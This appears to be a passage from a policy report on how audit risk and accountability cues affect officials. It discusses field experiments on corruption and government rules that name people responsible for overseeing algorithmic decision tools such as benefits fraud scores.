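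Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing tender documents, so officials had little reason to fear prison. This may be why about a fifth of the money was still missing even where an audit was certain. Officials probably had more to fear from the village meeting. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and missing spending there fell to an estimated 6%.

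The audits also led to officials' relatives getting more of the paid jobs on audited projects. Auditors did not check who worked on them. Olken suggests that nepotism may have replaced some of the theft, although officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

In a separate test, Olken sent villagers hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending did not fall significantly on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing spending where no audit was due, but not where one was. An agency that already audits its staff credibly might likewise gain little from a further accountability cue.

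### Higher audit risk in Brazil

Few agencies can afford to audit everything. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2018) worked with Brazil's federal audit agency to test a smaller increase in audit risk. The agency already chose municipalities by public lottery, and each normally had about a 5% chance of being audited in a given year. In May 2009, the agency drew 120 municipalities and wrote to tell their mayors that auditors would visit 30 of them a year later, which raised the chance to 25%.

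Auditors then examined purchasing, primary health care and a cash transfer programme for poor families. The table compares municipalities at normal risk with those at higher risk.

| | Normal audit risk | Change with higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | Down about 15 points |
| The same, where officials could restrict which firms competed | 37% | Down about 19 points |
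| Households visited by a health worker less than once a month | About 50% | No significant change |
| Households that needed a doctor and did not see one | 22% | No significant change |
| Households receiving the wrong amount of cash | 14% | No significant change |

Litschig and Zamboni attribute this pattern to how easily auditors can prove an offence and how severely the law punishes it. Purchasing officials must document every step, and those who commit fraud can go to prison. A health worker who skips her visits can at worst lose her job, and auditors have only the families' word against hers. The cash transfers had fewer problems to correct, perhaps because neighbours and programme managers can easily see how many children a family has. Litschig and Zamboni also cite a study in Ghana, where health facilities mostly followed the rules for distributing bed nets and the threat of an audit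 did not change their performance.

The explanation is plausible, but the health results are too imprecise to confirm it. The 95% confidence interval for missed monthly visits runs from 21 points fewer to 21 points more. The letters also went to mayors, so many nurses may never have heard about the higher risk.

Officials can also respond to an audit notice by doing less of the work auditors will examine. Ramos (2018), in *Estimating the nature of political corruption*, found that Brazilian mayors who faced a higher probability of audit requested less money for infrastructure projects. This benefits the public if the mayors would have wasted the money, but not if their towns needed the projects. A caseworker who expects an audit might similarly leave difficult claims for a colleague, which would lower her own error rate without helping claimants.

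### An audit notice compared with a reminder

The notices in Indonesia and Brazil told officials which body would review their work and how likely a review was, unlike the line "You are responsible for this decision" on a caseworker's screen. Auditors then came as announced, and officials could lose money, votes or their jobs because of the findings.

Neither experiment separated the effect of the message from the effect of the audit risk behind it. Litschig and Zamboni acknowledge this, though they expect that the letter alone had a far smaller effect. An agency could measure the message's effect without deceiving anyone by telling a randomly chosen half of its offices their existing audit risk and telling the other half nothing. The risk would be the same for both halves, so any difference between them would come from the message.

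Officials also judge for themselves how seriously to take a notice. *Do government audits reduce corruption?* points out that Brazilian mayors do not know how likely future audits are and plausibly revise their beliefs after they or other mayors are audited.

The effects of monitoring may also fade. Litschig and Zamboni describe a scheme in India that recorded whether nurses came to work. Absences fell at first, but after eighteen months the scheme had stopped working because its administrators had undermined it. In Buenos Aires, the prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by about 15% when the city began to monitor them, but nine months later the reduction was only about 10%.

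Even a prompt with no audit behind it may change how officials work. In Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, 95 analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency handled 1,405 cases, some of which displayed a non-binding completion date. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish the dated cases on time, compared with an average of 40% for all cases. The evidence is fairly weak, since the estimate is significant only at the 10% level and may partly reflect analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones. The dates were not an accountability cue, because nobody told analysts that they would have to answer for missing one. Analysts also knew from the dates exactly what to do and when, whereas a caseworker who sees a responsibility notice has to work out what to do differently.

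### When reviewers cause the problem

More review does not always improve officials' work. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) studied 600 officers who bought supplies for government offices in Punjab, Pakistan. Before a supplier could receive payment, the officer had to send the paperwork to a monitor at the Accountant General's office, who could delay the payment by demanding more documents. This review was in addition to the ordinary audit after the end of the year.

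The researchers randomly gave some officers more freedom. These officers received about $1,000 in cash they could spend without prior approval. The finance department also sent out a list of the documents monitors could lawfully require, which stopped monitors from inventing new demands. The later audit still covered everything the officers bought.

Across more than 21,000 purchases of simple goods such as printing paper, the extra freedom lowered prices by about 9% without lowering quality. Prices fell by up to 20% where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, but did not fall where the monitor approved purchases promptly. The officers received the cash and the list together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

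When Bandiera and colleagues asked what would damage their careers, officers named incomplete paperwork as a severe obstacle much more often than overpaying, even though the government's stated aim was value for money. Similarly, a caseworker who expects more trouble for an empty reasons box than for a wrong decision will make sure to fill in the box.

The Pakistani results are most relevant to agencies that require a supervisor to approve an override before it takes effect. If the supervisor is slow, the caseworker can avoid the delay by following the tool. A review after the decision would not cause this delay, though she might still fear it. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, similarly recommends more freedom before a purchase and a rigorous audit afterwards.

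### What officials have to answer for

The list of permitted documents in Punjab made the monitors' standard more specific, but officials may respond differently when an agency does the same to their own standard. In *Accountable for What?*, Aleksovska predicted that people held accountable for following specific rules would put less effort into a decision than people held to a general standard, much as people think less hard when they know their audience's views. She also predicted that specific rules would make decisions more impartial because they leave less room for personal preferences.

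An online experiment with written scenarios and a classroom experiment tentatively supported the prediction about effort but not the one about impartiality. The results are too uncertain to show how agencies should word cues, but they suggest a trade-off worth testing. An auditor can easily check whether a caseworker has followed the instruction "You must compare the payslips with the bank statements," but the caseworker may stop there. Telling her "You must be able to defend this decision" might make her think about the whole file, though compliance would be harder to check.

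Other experiments on accountability give some reason for optimism. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen) reviewed 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016 and found many desirable effects on how people decide and behave, though mostly outside government offices.

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) comes closer to official work. Professional regulators and students judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information, under varying conditions of accountability. According to a summary by Accountable Governance, a research site at Utrecht University, accountability may improve regulators' decision time and recall of information, and may protect them from recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one read last. These effects could help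 a caseworker with a long file, but they concern how she reaches a decision rather than whether it is correct. For example, she could remember every bank statement and still misjudge what a large deposit means.

### What carries over to algorithmic advice

Judging by the audit experiments, serving officials probably respond to credible notice of an audit even before anyone reviews their work. But the size of the effect on theft does not carry over to over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations. A village official who bills for gravel he never bought knows he is stealing and can stop as soon as he hears about the audit, whereas a caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation usually believes it is right. Fear of an audit can prevent her error only if it makes her look for it, which means spending twenty minutes on a file that is probably fine.

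In the simple model of blame and effort, whether the official checks a file depends heavily on the audit rate. Suppose again that the effort of checking a file is as bad for her as 0.15 units of blame, and that the recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that only audits reveal errors, and that auditors recognise every error they review. If they review every claim, she will check the file when the blame for an error exceeds 1.5 units. If they review one claim in four, the blame has to exceed 6 units, and if they review one in fifty, it has to exceed 75. If auditors recognise only half of the errors they review, these thresholds double.

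Auditors would probably miss many errors, because a wrongly accepted recommendation often leaves nothing to measure, whereas Olken's engineers could dig up a road and measure the gravel. An auditor who can see the score of 82 may also find the suspension reasonable because of that score, as the official did.

If ease of proof explains the Brazilian results, an audit notice will mainly change what auditors can document. Caseworkers might open more files and write longer reasons but follow as many wrong recommendations as before. Good paperwork may still be a useful sign, since Indonesian villages with better administrative scores from the auditors also had less money missing. An agency could check whether well-documented decisions are also more often correct before telling auditors to focus on the documents.

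The jobs given to relatives in Indonesia suggest that auditors should also choose carefully which decisions to sample. Reviewing only suspended claims gives caseworkers no new reason to look for forged claims the tool didn't flag, while reviewing only overrides makes following the tool the safer choice. A random sample of all decisions would avoid both problems.

Olken could treat any fall in a village's missing money as an improvement, because reducing theft has no obvious equivalent of an under-reliance error. A caseworker who fears an audit, however, can err by rejecting too many algorithmic recommendations.

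To find both kinds of error, auditors would have to decide a sample of claims themselves, without seeing the score or the caseworker's decision. If each claim took twenty minutes, an agency that handles 1,000 claims a week would need about 17 hours of auditors' time a week to review one claim in twenty.

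## Government rules that name a responsible person

Some government rules for algorithms require an agency to name someone responsible for the tool or for overseeing it. That person may be the caseworker who sees each recommendation, the owner of the scoring system, or a senior official who never reviews individual claims. Such rules are more common than rules requiring someone to decide a sample of claims again without seeing the score, which are rare.

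### The European Union's overseers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A benefits office that buys a fraud score is a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law that includes the July 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

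The office then chooses the overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support. They could be the caseworkers or a separate team. The office must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell claimants that the system helps decide their cases. If the office has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the national authority that enforces the Act.

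*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty on automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't decide how many claims a caseworker must process each day. Awareness of the bias may also help with only some errors. In Skitka's study, training reduced flight crews' commission errors but not their omission errors.

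Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Skitka's pairs of students made no fewer errors than students working alone, but each pair shared one task, and two people who check separately might do better.

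These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, which probably include a benefits fraud score, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products (Council of the European Union, 2026). The Council attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

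Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to comply for high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless a system's design changes significantly. A caseworker whose office installed its fraud-scoring system in 2025 may therefore wait almost four more years for the oversight the Act describes. Her office must already support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the amendment it need not guarantee any particular level.

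### Senior officials and system owners

Australia's rules name officials further from individual decisions. Under a federal policy that took effect in September 2024, agencies had 90 days to nominate accountable officials, as InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported. These officials were accountable for their agency's implementation of the policy, but the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* did not make them responsible for individual uses of AI. An agency could therefore have complied fully without making any particular person responsible for its fraud score.

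The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. The accompanying *Standard for accountability* requires every AI system within the policy's scope to have an accountable use case owner, who must assess the system's impact and then monitor and evaluate it regularly. The agency using the system records the owner's name and email address in a register, along with the system's purpose and risk ratings, and shares the register with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The agency using the system must also report new high-risk uses, but it can go ahead with them.

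Agencies may split the owner's role between several people or delegate its tasks. This can be sensible, since the technology team knows the model and the benefits team knows the claims, but it can also recreate the problem of many hands. The register has no compulsory field for overrides or errors, so the Digital Transformation Agency could read every entry without learning whether caseworkers check their files.

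Canada places responsibility higher up. As of April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gave responsibility for an automated system to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or to anyone else the head of the department named. That person had to publish an assessment of the system's likely impact before launch, apply the safeguards that matched the result, and keep the assessment up to date. The 2021 version also required a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022).

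In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued a memorandum instructing federal agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer and manage the risks of high-impact AI, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21*. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring and human oversight among the required safeguards. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance. If they exempt a high-impact system from the safeguards, they must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly.

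According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. This wording gives agencies some room to avoid the safeguards. An agency could argue that its fraud score is only advisory and that the caseworker's judgement is the principal basis for suspending a claim. An on-screen message telling the caseworker that the decision is hers would support that argument, even if she accepted nearly every recommendation.

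The Chief AI Officer may also face conflicting expectations. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose superiors judge her by how quickly the agency adopts AI has less reason to look for cases in which staff should have rejected the AI's advice.

Green cites 2020 guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. It called for "meaningful" human input and warned that the legal restrictions on automated decisions still apply when an official merely rubber-stamps a decision. Reviewers needed the competence and authority to disagree with the recommendation, and had to weigh it alongside the other evidence. As Green describes it, the guidance concerned how well someone reviewed a decision rather than whose name was on a register. Parliament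 has since rewritten those restrictions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which keeps the idea of meaningful human involvement.

| Rules | Who is responsible | Does this person see individual cases? | Who outside the agency can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (mostly from December 2027) | Overseers chosen by the deployer | Usually | National authorities |
| Australian policy | Accountable officials and use case owners | Usually not | Digital Transformation Agency, from the register |
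| Canadian directive (April 2024 text) | Assistant deputy minister or a substitute | Usually not | Anyone who reads the published assessment |
| US memorandum | Chief AI Officer | Usually not | OMB and the public, for waivers |
| UK guidance (2020) | The reviewer, not necessarily by name | Yes | Information Commissioner's Office |

A caseworker may never learn that the scoring system has a named owner. In that case, only the owner receives an accountability cue, and it can affect the caseworker's decisions only through changes the owner makes, such as raising the score at which the tool recommends suspension or giving staff more time per claim. The EU's rules are more likely to reach the caseworker directly, though Articles 14 and 26 don't require overseers to justify each decision.

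### Paperwork and case decisions

An auditor visiting the benefits office could probably confirm in a morning that the register names an owner, that the impact assessment exists and that the logs go back six months. These checks would show that the office had complied with much of its policy, but not whether caseworkers opened more files or followed fewer wrong recommendations after the owner's appointment.

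The reports that governments collect have the same limitation. In Australia, Canada and the United States, agencies are the first to report on their own compliance. Lists of waivers are also hard to interpret. An American agency that reports no waivers may meet every requirement, or it may have decided that none of its tools is high-impact.

Canadian officials evidently thought they needed better evidence. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, they proposed to "increase and verify departmental compliance" by having the assistant deputy minister sign a report, and to clarify the monitoring role of the government's Chief Information Officer. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* would have allowed only other senior officials to substitute for the assistant deputy minister, so that a department could not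 pass the responsibility down to a junior employee. The Secretariat planned to publish the revised directive in late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

These proposals suggest that the existing checks left the Secretariat unsure whether departments complied, but they don't show how many failed to comply. The signed report would not have shown what officials do with recommendations either. Under the draft wording, the assistant deputy minister would approve a summary of how the system's use is fair and effective, and submit it before the system goes into production, when no official has used it on a live claim. A pilot could provide some evidence, but it could not show what staff do after a year of seeing mostly good recommendations.

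The EU's logs could be more useful, because they may record what the tool recommended in each case. An auditor would still need the official's decision and an independent judgement of the right decision. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs. If a claimant wins an appeal a year after her payments stopped, the office may already have deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep logs for longer.

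If the Brazilian audits are any guide, paperwork will improve first. Owners of AI systems who answer for an impact assessment will probably make sure it is complete. Whether they also look for wrong decisions depends on whether anyone asks about such errors.

European authorities could use the postponement to test whether appointing overseers improves decisions. A benefits office could measure its error rates now and again after it appoints its overseers. Without the first measurement, it may be unable to tell in 2028 whether its decisions have improved, even if it has complete records of who was responsible.

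### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular recommendation, such as a caseworker's decision to accept a fraud score. Twenty of the texts restrict decisions that computers make alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame for the tools' errors to front-line staff.

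Restrictions on fully automated decisions are easy to avoid, because an agency can add an official who clicks "accept". Giving her real discretion does not solve the problem if she uses it badly. Green cites many studies in which people rejected accurate recommendations and accepted inaccurate ones. In one example, London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

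Green is no more optimistic about "meaningful" oversight. Policies that call for it usually specify that officials should be free to disagree with the tool, understand it and consider all the evidence. But he cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and instructions to verify. He also sees a basic mismatch in agencies adopting a tool because it predicts better than their staff and then asking the same staff to find its mistakes.

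Some guidance might even increase errors. Green points out that, under guidance from European and British regulators, a decision may count as solely automated if officials agree with the tool too often. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and officials feel they must override 10 to show they are really involved. Even if they catch all five mistakes, they must also reject five correct recommendations. The agency would then make as many wrong decisions as if officials had accepted every recommendation, although it would have better evidence of human involvement.

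Telling officials to use a tool without relying on it can also be contradictory. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that can't change any has no purpose. A caseworker has a similar problem when she reads a notice that the fraud score is advisory and the decision is hers, because the notice doesn't help her decide how much weight to give a score of 82.

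Green's main example of misplaced blame is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time.

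Green would make agencies justify their tools before using them. An agency would have to write a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision and giving evidence that staff can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council approves it.

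The US requirement to test high-impact systems before deployment is a step toward what Green proposes, but it would meet his proposal only if agencies tested the tool together with the people who use it.

### Responsibility without authority

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how organisations divide work. After an office introduces an algorithm, a caseworker who used to assess claims may have to review the algorithm's assessments instead, often without new training and with more claims to process. She has less influence over the outcome but keeps the same responsibility for it. Adensamer and her co-authors object that "responsibility can never exceed the scope for decision-making".

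They also distinguish "retail bias", the limited effect of one official's prejudice, from "wholesale bias", which affects everyone a system assesses. The same distinction applies to ordinary errors. Suppose a data fault gives 400 honest claimants a month a high fraud score, and an office divides their claims equally among 50 caseworkers. Each caseworker sees eight, which may be too few to notice a pattern. If a responsibility notice helps each caseworker catch two, 300 honest claimants still lose their payments. Someone who can see all the claims and has the authority to suspend the tool could protect all 400.

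Adensamer and colleagues worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, to build VerA, a digital questionnaire for finding such mismatches. An organisation enters who develops, uses, evaluates and secures its system, who has to answer for various failures, and who can stop the system or correct its data. VerA flags tasks assigned to nobody and people responsible for things they have no power to change. For example, it would flag a caseworker who has to answer for errors in a database that only the supplier can edit.

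The questionnaire identifies possible problems, but there is no evidence yet that it changes decisions. The pandemic disrupted the researchers' plans to try it in case studies, so they discussed it with academics and with representatives of employees and industry instead. They don't reject accountability for front-line staff. They accept the evidence from flight simulators that people who are held accountable check more thoroughly, and suggest that direct contact with the people affected might have the same effect on officials.

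### Why someone may still have to be named

One reply to Green's critique is that if nobody is responsible, nobody has a duty to step in. Much of the reasoning for this reply comes from Adensamer and colleagues, who warn of a "responsibility vacuum" in which managers, developers, data staff, auditors and caseworkers all contribute to a decision and each can assume that a problem is somebody else's. A claimant who wants to correct a mistake may then have no one to turn to.

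Naming a person as overseer can also give her standing inside the agency. A caseworker who thinks a score is wrong may hesitate to hold up the queue, but with a formal oversight role she can tell her manager that checking is part of her job. The EU's requirement that overseers have authority and support matters more here than its requirement to assign oversight to someone. British interviewees described the position of an overseer without authority as a "liability mismatch".

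There is little evidence for the reply. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught some of their tool's errors, but researchers did not compare them with staff who had less responsibility. The simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues supports the idea that accountability makes people check, though it didn't involve named owners or officials. The argument about standing is mostly about how organisations work, and researchers have hardly tested it.

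The evidence for Green's first claim is stronger, though it doesn't quite support his conclusion. For instance, the finding that judges usually make worse decisions when they override a risk tool is a good reason not to treat human review as sufficient protection. But it is little help in predicting whether judges would do better or worse if nobody held them responsible. Green leaves open how far training, better design or written justifications could improve oversight.

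Green's second claim rests mostly on examples. The Detroit case shows that leaders and suppliers can blame the people who used a tool, but it doesn't show how often they do so or whether the oversight rules caused it. Citizens may also be harder to distract than Green fears. Respondents in the Dutch survey did not excuse public bodies for an algorithm's discrimination, although managers rather than citizens decide whom to discipline.

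Green also argues that even if officials caught every mistake, a tool could still violate rights or expand surveillance, and good oversight would make the tool harder to oppose. For example, someone who thinks that the police should never use facial recognition has no reason to change her mind just because two officers now verify each match.

Green and his opponents disagree less about senior officials than about caseworkers. Green wants leaders to answer for the choice of a tool. The Australian and Canadian rules name an official who can be questioned about that choice but, unlike his proposal, they don't make the agency wait for public approval. But that official can't replace a caseworker who looks at the claim, since the caseworker may be the only one to notice that a large deposit came from the sale of a car.

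An agency could test how to divide responsibility by randomly assigning its offices to name the caseworker, the system's owner or both as responsible. Investigators could count errors. They could also plant a fault in a test version of the tool and measure the time until someone reports it and until someone with the authority to do so suspends the tool.
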